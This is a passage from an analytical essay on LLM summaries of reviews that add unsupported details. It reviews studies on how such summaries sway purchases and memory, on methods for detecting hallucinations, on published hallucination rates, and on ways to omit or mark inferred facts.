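The cast of another version could be more useful than filler, even though it is false. Lady Gaga's name suggests a film about music and fame, which also describes the 1976 version. Her name could help a program sort reviews by genre, but it could also mislead a search for her films.

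## What altered summaries do to the people who read them

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond when a summary is more favorable than the review it summarizes. Seventy people read either original product reviews or summaries by language models, then said whether they would buy the product. They chose to buy about 52 percent of the time after reading the reviews and about 84 percent of the time after reading the summaries.

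The paper describes this as people being 32 percent more likely to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points. Relative to 52 percent, the increase is about 60 percent. The effect on price was much smaller. People would pay 4.5 percent more for the same product after reading the summary.

### Changed framing in the purchase experiment

The experiment used only summaries that had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive one. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for extreme cases. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes a summary that presents a headlamp as bright, versatile and perfect for camping. The reviewer had also complained about a stiff headband and an awkward charging port, and taken off two stars.

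The purchase effect therefore concerns changed framing, not added facts. The headlamp summary misleads by leaving out complaints, and the experiment did not test whether an invented feature would also make people more likely to buy the headlamp. The experiment also had no group that read faithful summaries, so some of the effect could come from the summaries being shorter or better written than the reviews.

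The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the published test makes it look more certain than it is. The reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 700 answers, or about ten per person. A standard chi-squared test treats every answer as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

To find out how often summaries change a text's sentiment, the researchers had six models summarize 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They chose the longest reviews, which averaged about 2,200 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then labeled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label differed from their source's.

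| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5 | 41.9 |

The average of all twelve figures is 26.4 percent, which is the rate in the published abstract. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* applies nearly the same figure to reviews, but the average for reviews alone is 22.4 percent.

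Some of these changes may be labeling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it made independent errors on a review and its summary, the two labels would differ about 15 percent of the time even when the sentiment had not changed, which is as high as the rates for three of the models. The true figure is probably lower, because a review that is hard to label likely has a summary that is hard to label in the same way.

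The changes also went in both directions. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks them down for four of the models. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Only about 4 percent of the reviews were neutral or negative but had a positive summary, the kind of change that the purchase experiment used. If each of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, summarizing every review would raise purchases by about 1.3 points. Summaries that made positive reviews neutral could cancel some or all of that increase.

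### The 60 percent hallucination figure

The same paper's widely quoted hallucination rate of 60 percent comes from a separate test that involved no summaries. The Live Science headline *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* goes on to mention an "alarming 60% hallucination rate", which suggests that most of the summaries contained hallucinations.

In that test, models judged whether news descriptions were true. The researchers collected 2,801 descriptions of political news published after the models' training data ended and used software to write a negated version of each. A model passed a pair only if it accepted the true version and rejected the negated one. Alessa and colleagues report that the models hallucinated on 60.33 percent of questions about this recent news.

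The models had no article to consult, so their wrong answers reflect guesses about facts they lacked and don't measure how often a model adds facts to a review it has just read. The results are also hard to interpret as a test of recent knowledge, because some models did badly on older news too. According to the earlier version of the paper, Llama 3 8B passed 26 percent of pairs from before its cutoff and 21 percent from after it. Random yes-or-no answers would pass 25 percent.

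### False details in memory

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that a false summary can change what people report having seen for themselves. Their participants, all adults in the United States, watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approached an intersection, turned and hit a pedestrian. The intersection had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary that gave either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions about the video.

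Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6 percent of those who read an accurate summary identified the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read a misleading one. Someone who had forgotten the sign and guessed would be right half the time, so a score below 50 percent means some people adopted the wrong sign from the summary.

A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose that a share $f$ of each group answered according to the summary, and that everyone else was right with probability $q$. Then

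$$f + (1-f)q = 0.836 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-f)q = 0.448,$$

which gives $f = 0.388$ and $q \approx 0.73$. On these assumptions, about 39 percent of people followed the summary. Some of them may never have noticed the sign and had nothing else to go on, so the figure doesn't show how many had a correct memory that the summary replaced.

People remembered the rest of the video well. The Russian article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (Khusainov, 2026) reports that they averaged 91.4 percent on the other 11 questions. For example, 96.6 percent knew that the accident happened in daytime, a detail the summary did not mention.

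The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had. After a misleading summary, 46.3 percent of the first group and 43.4 percent of the second identified the right sign. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing an AI wrote the summary offered "zero cognitive defense". That conclusion is too strong. If the groups were similar in size, each had only about 80 people, so a ten-point improvement in accuracy from the label could easily have gone undetected, although the results would have clearly shown an effect large enough to prevent most of the errors.

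The researchers introduced the wrong signs by editing the description of the sign in a ChatGPT summary, so the experiment measures what an error does once it is in a summary, not how often errors appear. To study frequency, they had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarize both animations five times. Each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 errors. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that 60 percent of the summaries added something the video did not show, such as extra pedestrians, extra vehicles or erratic driving.

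The omissions were more striking. On average, the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the central details, and 19 of the 20 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. The models had ample room to mention it, since the prompt asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip. With only two similar clips and one prompt, these rates are weak evidence about video summaries in general, and weaker evidence about summaries of text, which don't require a model to work out what happens on a screen.

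### From a video to a written review

The finding about memory may carry over better than the error rates, because psychologists have produced similar effects without AI since the 1970s. In a 1974 experiment that SmarterArticles recounts, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. A week later, people whose question had used "smashed" were more likely than others to report broken glass, although the film showed none. The glass is closer to an unsupported detail in a summary than the wrong road sign is, because it was a plausible addition to the film, whereas the sign contradicted something in the video.

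In 1978, Loftus and two colleagues tested more than 1,200 people in experiments with stop and yield signs. Misleading information had a larger effect when it came just before the memory test than when it came right after the event. In the 2026 experiment, people read the summary just before the test, so the effect might have been smaller if they had read it earlier.

Evidence from written sources is weaker. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and then either read an AI summary or talked with a chatbot. Those who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who received honest information or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. The misleading chatbot had the largest effect, so a false detail may distort memory more in a conversation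 about a review than in a summary of it.

Another difference from the video is that people can usually go back to a written source. Someone who wonders whether a reviewer really praised Lady Gaga can reread a three-sentence review in seconds, if the site shows it and they think to check.

### Explanations that experts liked

Expertise may not help much if readers judge a text by how useful and natural it seems. Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, had 12 experts on films, books and restaurants rate recommendations and the explanations that came with them. The experts gave GPT-4's explanations 4.21 out of 5, and those of a conventional recommender that used fixed templates 2.87. Better recommendations did not account for this gap, since the two systems were about equally accurate. The item a user had chosen was in the conventional recommender's top ten 31.2 percent of the time and in GPT-4's 29.8 percent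 of the time.

The score of 4.21 averages ratings for how informative, personal, faithful and useful the explanations were, so it also doesn't show that their claims about the items were true. An explanation rated 2 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else would average 4.25. Mehta therefore measured accuracy separately, as the share of an explanation's claims about an item that the item's catalog data confirmed.

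Even that measure would miss invented facts about the user. In one scenario, the user asked for "a thoughtful movie for a rainy Sunday afternoon". GPT-4 inferred that the user wanted a slower pace, emotional depth and indoor settings, and Mehta counts this as a correct reading of unstated preferences. The first two are reasonable guesses, but nothing in the request suggests indoor settings. The users were scripted, so nobody could ask them whether the guesses were right. GPT-4 scored 4.34 for inferences of this kind, higher than for meeting users' explicit requests.

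The ratings have a further weakness. Each expert rated 70 to 80 of the 847 scenarios, so most scenarios probably had only one rater.

### Why a plausible addition is hard to notice

Someone who reads the *A Star Is Born* summary without the review cannot tell which statements came from the reviewer. "The reviewer cried" and "the reviewer loved Lady Gaga" both look like reports of what the reviewer wrote. The reader can reject only what seems implausible, and a model's additions are usually plausible because models tend to generate probable words.

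Suppose that 10 of every 100 details in a set of summaries are additions, and that 95 percent of the supported details and 90 percent of the additions seem plausible. A reader who rejects every implausible detail keeps 85.5 supported details and 9 additions on average. The share of additions falls only from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, and the reader has also rejected 4.5 details that the writer gave.

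Summaries can also make people less likely to read the reviews that would expose a fact the summary added. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries raised purchase rates and led users to explore more hotels instead of reading detailed reviews. That may be convenient, but it means many customers see only the summary.

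Distrusting AI doesn't fully protect readers either. In *First Impressions* (2026), people ranked AI summaries below user reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. But the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Readers may also see no conflict when a summary adds a detail that the reviews don't mention, such as a claim about the cast.

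The reviewer is better placed to object, but may not. If they did watch the 2018 film, the title and cast in the summary match what they remember, so they could easily approve it without noticing that their review never named anyone. They would be checking the summary against their memory of the film instead of against what they wrote.

The added opinion is riskier because a reviewer who cried at the film and has since heard Lady Gaga's songs many times may well agree that they loved her in it, even if they didn't think so when they wrote the review. The participants who misremembered the road sign had seen it one or two days earlier, while an author may see a summary of a review months after writing it. Neither memory experiment asked authors to check summaries of their own writing, so we don't know how often they would accept such additions.

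## Finding unsupported details and measuring how common they are

Readers rarely notice plausible unsupported details, so developers usually have a program compare each summary with its source. A language model splits the summary into short claims. The same model or another one then checks each claim against the source, and the program combines the results into a score.

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, describe a simple version. For each claim $i$, a model estimates the probability $P_i$ that the source supports it. If the claims are independent, the probability that the source supports all of them is

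$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i.$$

Suppose a summary of the *A Star Is Born* review makes five claims, and a checker gives them the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Probability that the review supports it |
|---|---|
| The singer drinks too much | 0.98 |
| His career falls apart as hers takes off | 0.97 |
| The reviewer cried | 0.95 |
| The film is *A Star Is Born* | 0.30 |
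| Lady Gaga plays the heroine | 0.05 |

The product is $0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \times 0.30 \times 0.05 \approx 0.014$, so the summary almost certainly contains something the review doesn't support. But a user can't tell from this number that most of the summary is sound, because a summary with a single claim rated 0.014 would get the same score. Long summaries also score badly even when they are mostly right. Twenty claims rated 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, although on average 19 of them are supported.

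The share of supported claims is more informative. Three of the five claims score above 0.5, so the share is 60 percent, and the user can see from the individual scores which two to distrust. But a model can raise the share by adding trivial claims that the source obviously supports.

The independence assumption is also doubtful for this kind of summary. A checker that recognizes the film and accepts the title will probably accept the cast too, so its errors on the two claims go together. (The paper's text classifies a summary as hallucinated when the product is above a threshold. This must be a slip, because a high product means the summary is probably correct.)

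George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a collection of documents with both faithful and subtly altered summaries. The method was right 71.2 percent of the time with ChatGPT as the checker, compared with 61.2 percent when ChatGPT reasoned about the whole summary. ChatGPT scored 63.3 percent when it listed and checked all the claims in one response, so most of the gain came from checking each claim separately. The method barely helped GPT-4, which scored 76.2 percent with it and 75.5 percent without it.

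The researchers then used the method to count hallucinations in answers to 200 research questions. Each answer summarized the abstracts of eight papers. The checker found 1.26 hallucinations per summary for GPT-4. The researchers reviewed about a hundred of its labels and agreed with all of the "supported" labels but only 66 percent of the "unsupported" ones, so they reduced the estimate by a third, to 0.84. They applied the same reduction to three other models, although a checker may make different mistakes on different models' writing.

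### Separating true additions from false ones

Claim checking finds details that lack support but does not determine whether they are true. In 2021, Cao and colleagues tried to do this for names, places, dates and numbers without looking anything up. For each such entity $e$, they compared two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{post}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S).$$

Here $c$ is the rest of the summary and $S$ is the source. One model estimates the probability of the hidden entity from $c$ alone, and a second model uses both $c$ and $S$. The researchers expected both probabilities to be low for a false addition, because the source gives no evidence for it. For a true addition, the source should provide evidence even without stating it.

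In one example, a BBC article about asylum quotas calls Juncker only "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article never gives his first name or office, but it makes both easy to guess.

The researchers labeled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries generated by BART. The articles supported 67.7 percent of the entities. Another 15.5 percent were true additions and 14.8 percent were false additions, so about half of the added entities were true. The rest misstated something in the article. Maynez and colleagues had found far fewer true additions in the same news collection, partly because they used a stricter rule for counting a summary as true.

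To classify a new entity, the method finds the 20 labeled entities most like it, based on the two probabilities and whether the entity appears in the article. It separated true entities from false ones with 91.0 percent accuracy, while calling every entity true would have scored about 85 percent. In a harder test with three categories, only 61 percent of the entities it labeled as true additions were correct, and it detected 56 percent of the false ones.

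These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method has a limit that a better model would not remove. Including the review of *A Star Is Born* in the input would raise the probability a model assigns to "Lady Gaga", whichever version the reviewer had watched. That probability measures how likely the name is according to the model, so it can't show whether the reviewer watched the 1976 film or the 2018 one.

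For deciding whether an entity was supported at all, simply searching the article for the entity's words was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 93.1 percent for the full method. A word search would also flag "Gaga" in the summary of the review, because the name isn't there. It would miss additions that contain no new name, such as the claim that the reviewer loved the film, and it can wrongly flag a sound paraphrase.

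### When the judge also knows the film

A language model is an attractive judge because it can handle paraphrases. But if a summarizer adds Lady Gaga's name to a summary of a review of *A Star Is Born*, the judge may accept the name as supported because she was in the film, even though the review doesn't mention her. The same background knowledge would then cause both the error and the failure to detect it.

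In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to list every unsupported statement in 1,265 news summaries. The best F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was Claude's 0.67 out of 1.

The researchers then sorted 150 missed errors from each model. For all four models, the most common kind was a true detail that wasn't in the article. In one example, an article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly adds that the asteroid was Ryugu.

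To test whether the models' knowledge caused these misses, annotators took true details that a model had failed to flag as unsupported and replaced them with similar false ones, such as a different city. The model then flagged 88.1 percent of the replacements. The article supported neither version, so a model that relied only on the article should have treated them the same way.

The experiment lacked a control in which the model tried again without any change. The original errors were all ones the model had missed, and it might have caught some of them on a second attempt. But the models typically found about half of all errors, so a second attempt alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 88 percent.

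The models also raised false alarms. They often reported omissions, although their instructions were to check only what the summary contained, and they failed to recognize that some facts followed from the article.

Splitting the summary into claims did not solve these problems. A claim-by-claim method scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.60 when models reasoned freely about the whole summary. Most of the gap came from Gemini, whose score fell from 0.57 to 0.42, while the other three models' scores changed by 0.05 or less.

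This bias matters particularly for summaries of user content. If a model judge flags few details as unsupported, the summaries may be faithful, or they may contain many true additions that the judge did not flag. To find out which, a developer could use the annotators' substitution, replacing some correct cast lists with wrong ones and checking whether the judge starts flagging them.

### Probes and repeated answers

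Researchers have also looked for signs of hallucination inside a model. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave a source and a possible summary to a second model, which acted as an observer. They recorded the observer's internal state $\mathbf{h}$, a long list of numbers, at the summary's last token. A simple classifier, or *probe*, then estimated the probability of a hallucination as

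$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The method needs only one pass through the observer and no access to the model that wrote the summary.

The probe's F1 score was 0.99 on one news collection and 0.97 on another. It fell to 0.75 on short stories whose endings contradicted something earlier, as when a character described as bald goes for a haircut.

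The news scores probably overstate how well the probe would work in practice. The researchers created the hallucinations by telling a model to insert a plausible but unsupported or contradictory detail, and the faithful summaries by telling a model to keep strictly to the source. The probe may have learned to recognize deliberate insertions, which could differ from the facts a model adds on its own. The experiment also did not test true additions separately, and an observer that knows the film could have the same trouble with them as any other judge.

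When a program has no source to check against, it can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A common measure, *semantic entropy*, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$-\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the result is zero, which suggests that the model is sure of its answer. But a model may be consistently wrong, as GPT-4o usually was when it inferred film viewers' occupations.

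Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that all the answers fell into one group in 99 percent of the cases with hallucinations on a set of synthetic financial texts with easily confused names. On a set of ambiguous general questions, the figure was 39 percent.

The answers may have differed in some details despite the 99 percent figure, because the researchers grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings, and two paragraphs that differ only in a company's name can have very similar embeddings. A finer measure of similarity ranked a hallucinated case above a sound one 75 percent of the time for answers from GPT-5.4, but did no better than chance (50 percent) for answers from GPT-4.1-mini.

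Even a perfect consistency test would not show whether the review supports a detail in the summary. A model may name Lady Gaga in all ten summaries because it strongly associates her with the film, even though the reviewer didn't mention her.

### Asking for facts that are known to be absent

A more direct test is to ask for something the source does not contain. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such questions *canaries*. It tested commercial systems that are supposed to answer from documents they look up in a collection. Since the collection lacks the answer to a canary, any answer must have come from the model's memory or been made up. The judge only has to notice whether the system answered, so the judge's knowledge of the subject doesn't matter.

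The researchers asked each system 1,000 factual questions and gave it one document per question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers used these questions as canaries and asked each one three times, for 54 trials per system.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Canaries answered | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
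| Gemini | 96.8% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy and answered nearly every canary, usually correctly. An ordinary accuracy test rewards those correct answers, although the documents didn't support them. The researchers also scored the systems by giving 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. A system with probability $p$ of being right then gains by answering only if

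$$p - 4(1-p) > 0,$$

which means $p$ must be above 0.8. Any answer to a canary cost 4 points, even a correct one. By this measure, OpenAI's system came first with 0.862, ahead of Gemini with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.767.

The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and they used only 18 questions. Asking each one three times shows whether a system is consistent but adds much less information than asking 54 different questions would. OpenAI answered the equivalent of four canaries and CustomGPT.ai three, a difference too small to separate them. The gap between Gemini and the other two is too large for such doubts to matter. Gemini was also instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while CustomGPT.ai was not. However, the Gemini system used a Flash model with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its result may not apply to Google's stronger models.

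A direct question is more likely than a summary request to make a model supply a missing detail, but the test would be easy to adapt to summaries of film reviews. A developer could collect reviews that name no actors, request ordinary summaries, and use a word search to count the summaries that name one. If the site records which film each review is about, the developer could also check how many of the added names are correct.

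### What the published rates count

Published rates of hallucination in summaries range from a few percent to more than 80 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted and which summaries they chose.

*HALoGEN* counts each statement in a summary as hallucinated if the source does not entail it, even if the statement is true. By this standard, 3 percent of GPT-4's statements in news summaries were hallucinated, compared with 2 percent of GPT-3.5's and 9 percent of OLMo 7B's. GPT-3.5, which judged the statements, disagreed with human annotators on 9 of 100 statements, so a rate of 2 or 3 percent could easily be several times too high or too low.

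The researchers classified 100 flagged statements by hand. They found that 83 misstated the article and 17, described above, added to it. Maynez and colleagues had found more additions than misstatements, and much of the difference is probably because their systems were trained on summaries that added facts.

The judge may also explain some of it, because people saw only statements that GPT-3.5 had already flagged. If GPT-3.5 accepted true additions, as the judges tested by Peisakhovsky and colleagues did, those additions never reached the sample, and the actual share of additions is above 17 percent.

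For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues had human annotators label summaries written by ten models. An addition is *benign* if it is clearly absent from the source but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. A case is *questionable* if people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and the rest are *unwanted*. The table gives the percentage of summaries with a hallucination under increasingly broad definitions.

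| Model | Unwanted only | Also questionable | Also benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9 | 78.7 | 85.3 |

Claude looks much more faithful than Mistral when only unwanted hallucinations count, but almost equally faithful when benign ones count too. For a summary of a review, the relevant measure includes benign hallucinations, because a correct title or cast list that the reviewer never gave would often qualify as benign.

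All these rates are high because the researchers chose passages whose summaries had produced disagreement among automatic detectors. This choice also explains much of why the detectors did poorly on the set, with balanced accuracy between 45 and 58 percent, when guessing would score 50.

Measurements on a travel site come closer to user content. *Generating Hotel Highlights from Unstructured Text using LLMs* (Kamath, Same and Mahamood, 2024) describes a system that writes short selling points from hotel descriptions and guest reviews for trivago, a hotel-search company. In a test, 119 people compared 120 highlights with the hotels' descriptions. They found no problem in 53.2 percent of judgments, an addition in 23.4 percent, a contradiction in 13.7 percent and both in 9.7 percent.

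These are shares of judgments, and people often disagreed about the same highlight. Agreement was 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the paper's examples shows why the task is hard. The description says breakfast is available every morning for a surcharge, and the highlight reads "Breakfast is served daily in the dining room." The researchers call this a contradiction because it leaves out the surcharge. The description also doesn't mention a dining room, but their explanation doesn't point this out.

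Annotation was even less reliable in a follow-up study of the same system. For *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 people to mark errors in 496 highlights. The annotators marked no errors in 58 percent of the highlights, something a reader couldn't check against the description in 20 percent, something misleading in 19 percent and something incorrect in 7 percent. But only 24 percent of the annotators passed two attention tests, and when experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages, they found no error in 32. The highlights were therefore probably more faithful than the annotators judged.

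The follow-up also compared automatic methods with the earlier judgments. The share of a highlight's words that appeared in the description correlated at 0.63 with the share of people who found an error. The correlation was 0.67 for a recent model trained to detect entailment, but only 0.08 for an older one. In a separate test, GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Gemma 3 came closest to the human pattern but marked too few uncheckable details, a category that includes invented amenities.

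Even carefully built datasets contain labeling errors that change the measured hallucination rates. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check two older sets of news summaries. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the two models' answers and the original label did not all match. When both models' answers differed from the label, the reviewers agreed with the models 71 percent of the time on one set and 87 percent on the other. With the revised labels, the share of summaries with hallucinations rose from 51.9 to 56.2 percent on the first set and from 18.4 to 20.5 percent on the second.

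The reviewers read the models' explanations before deciding, which could have swayed them. They also skipped every summary on which both models' judgments matched the label, so any true addition that the original annotators and the models had all accepted stayed in the set as faithful.

### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The most recent large measurements are of AI Overviews, the answers Google generates above its search results. They show that rates can differ widely even for one product.

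*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that, of 98,020 small claims in answers to trending searches, one in nine lacked support in the pages the answers cited.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives a much higher rate for medical searches. According to HallOumi, an automatic checker, the cited pages did not support 52.9 percent of the statements it could score. It could score only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements in the answers. Most of the rest had no citation, cited a page the checker couldn't read, or were headings and conversational text. The rate depends heavily on which statements are counted, since the unsupported ones make up about 27 percent of all 24,060.

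| What counts as unsupported | Out of which statements | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements that failed the check | All statements | 26.8% |
| Cited statements that failed the check | Scored statements | 52.9% |
| Those plus factual statements with no citation | Scored statements plus uncited factual ones | 66.6% |

Oumi, an AI start-up, reports that about half of AI Overviews contained facts that the cited sources did not support. This need not conflict with the finding of one claim in nine, because Oumi counted whole answers. If each claim has an 11 percent chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, then the chance that an answer with six claims contains at least one is

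$$1 - 0.89^6 \approx 0.50.$$

Oumi's analysis for the *New York Times* also measured whether the answers were true. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 91 percent of the answers to 4,326 searches were correct when Google used its Gemini 3 model, but the linked pages did not confirm 56 percent of those correct answers. With the earlier Gemini 2, 85 percent were correct, and the pages did not confirm 37 percent of those. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

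The choice of judge can also make rates differ. If a share $r$ of claims is really unsupported, and a judge catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, it will report a rate of

$$rs + (1-r)f.$$

Suppose 20 percent of claims are unsupported. A lenient judge that catches half of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of supported claims will flag 11.6 percent of all claims. A strict judge that catches 95 percent but wrongly flags 40 percent of supported claims will flag 51 percent. These judges are hypothetical, but their results are close to the published rates for trending and medical searches, so the two sets of answers could in principle be equally faithful. To find out, researchers would need to hand-check a sample of the claims that each real judge accepted and a sample of those it rejected. For summaries of reviews, the accepted claims matter most, because they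 would include any cast list that the judge accepted as correct even though it didn't come from the reviews.

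## Keeping inferred facts out, or marking them

Before trying to stop a model from adding facts, a developer has to decide whether to allow any. Suppose that including a fact brings a gain of $G$ if it is right and a loss of $L$ if it is wrong, and that it is right with probability $p$. Leaving it out brings neither. Including it pays on average if

$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

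In a search index, a correct title helps people find the review, while a wrong one adds a result they can skip. If $G = 1$ and $L = 0.2$, the threshold is $0.2/1.2$, or about 0.17. In a published summary, a wrong cast list misinforms readers and makes the reviewer look careless. If $G = 1$ and $L = 10$, the threshold is $10/11$, or about 0.91. These values are illustrative. The model in the earlier example names the right film 80 percent of the time and the right cast 76 percent of the time, so both facts would belong in the index but not in the published summary.

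The gain depends on the information the site already has. If the site can look up the cast in its own catalog, a generated cast list adds almost nothing. As $G$ approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, so even a very reliable guess isn't worth including.

The rule also needs a probability that fits the particular review. On a forum for fans of 1970s cinema, a guess that an unspecified version of *A Star Is Born* is the 2018 one might be right only one time in ten, which is too low even for the index. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to this probability. A developer could instead collect reviews of known films, hide the titles, and count how often the model identifies the film correctly, with separate counts for remakes and obscure films. This test wouldn't work for the claim that the reviewer loved Lady Gaga, because only the reviewer could confirm it.

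### Marking a guess

A summary can also include a fact and mark it as a guess, as in "This is probably the 2018 version." A marked guess should do less harm if it is wrong, and may help slightly less if it is right. Suppose marking lowers the loss in a published summary from 10 to 2 and the gain from 1 to 0.8. The threshold falls to $2/2.8$, or about 0.71, so a cast list with a 76 percent chance of being right now qualifies. Stating the fact outright is better than marking it only if

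$$p - 10(1-p) > 0.8p - 2(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.98. With these values, the summary should omit facts below 0.71, mark those between 0.71 and 0.98, and state the rest plainly.

How much marking reduces the loss depends on whether readers notice the mark and take it into account. In the road-sign experiment, labeling the whole summary as AI-written had no clear effect on what people remembered. A mark on a specific fact gives readers more information, but the experiment did not test that.

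Marking is easier if the model returns stated and inferred facts in separate fields. For the review of *A Star Is Born*, the result might look like this:

| Field | Content | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plot | A hard-drinking rock singer falls as the woman he discovers rises | anywhere |
| Stated reaction | The reviewer cried | anywhere |
| Inferred title | *A Star Is Born* | search index, or published with a mark |
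| Inferred version | 2018 | search index only |
| Inferred opinion | none | none |

Each program can then apply its own threshold to the same record, which it can't easily do with a single paragraph. The fields need to accept "unknown" or "none", because a model that has to fill in every field is more likely to guess, as with the occupations of film viewers. The model may also put an inferred fact in the wrong field, so the stated facts still need checking.

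### Instructions to use only the source

The easiest way to keep inferred facts out is to tell the model to use only the review and leave out anything that isn't in it, but this instruction isn't reliable on its own. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) told four models with 7 to 13 billion weights to answer questions "using only the references listed above". When the passages contained substituted answers, as in the test by Longpre and colleagues, the models gave the substitute only 36 to 47 percent of the time. The researchers didn't run the same questions without the instruction, so it may still have helped.

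Giving a model permission to report missing information is similarly unreliable. In tests by Belem and colleagues and by do Rosario and colleagues, GPT-4o and a Gemini system often answered despite instructions to decline when the source lacked the information. These results show how often models fail with the instruction, but not how much worse they would do without it. A developer could measure the difference by summarizing the same reviews with and without the instruction and counting the names in the summaries that don't appear in the reviews.

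A strict instruction could also lead a model to leave out a useful, sound inference, such as that the film is about musicians, because the reviewer never states it explicitly.

Other prompt changes can make a summary more like its source without necessarily making it more faithful. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), Jaaouine and King used seven prompts to have six models summarize the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology. They scored each summary by averaging six measures of its similarity to the abstract.

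| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" and the abstract | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| The same request with five named sections | 0.576 |
| Basic prompt, with one key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Basic prompt, with one random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Basic prompt, with two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| Basic prompt, with two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

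Repeating random sentences raised the score more than repeating those most relevant to the abstract's methods, results and conclusion, so it is doubtful that repetition worked by directing the models to important content. The models may have just copied more. A summary that copied the whole abstract would get a perfect score, and one invented name in a close copy would barely lower it. Jaaouine and King treat similarity as an indirect measure of hallucination, but it is a poor measure of how many facts a model adds.

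Removing clues from the source isn't dependable either, because models can recognize works even after someone has replaced the names.

### Subtracting what the model would write without the source

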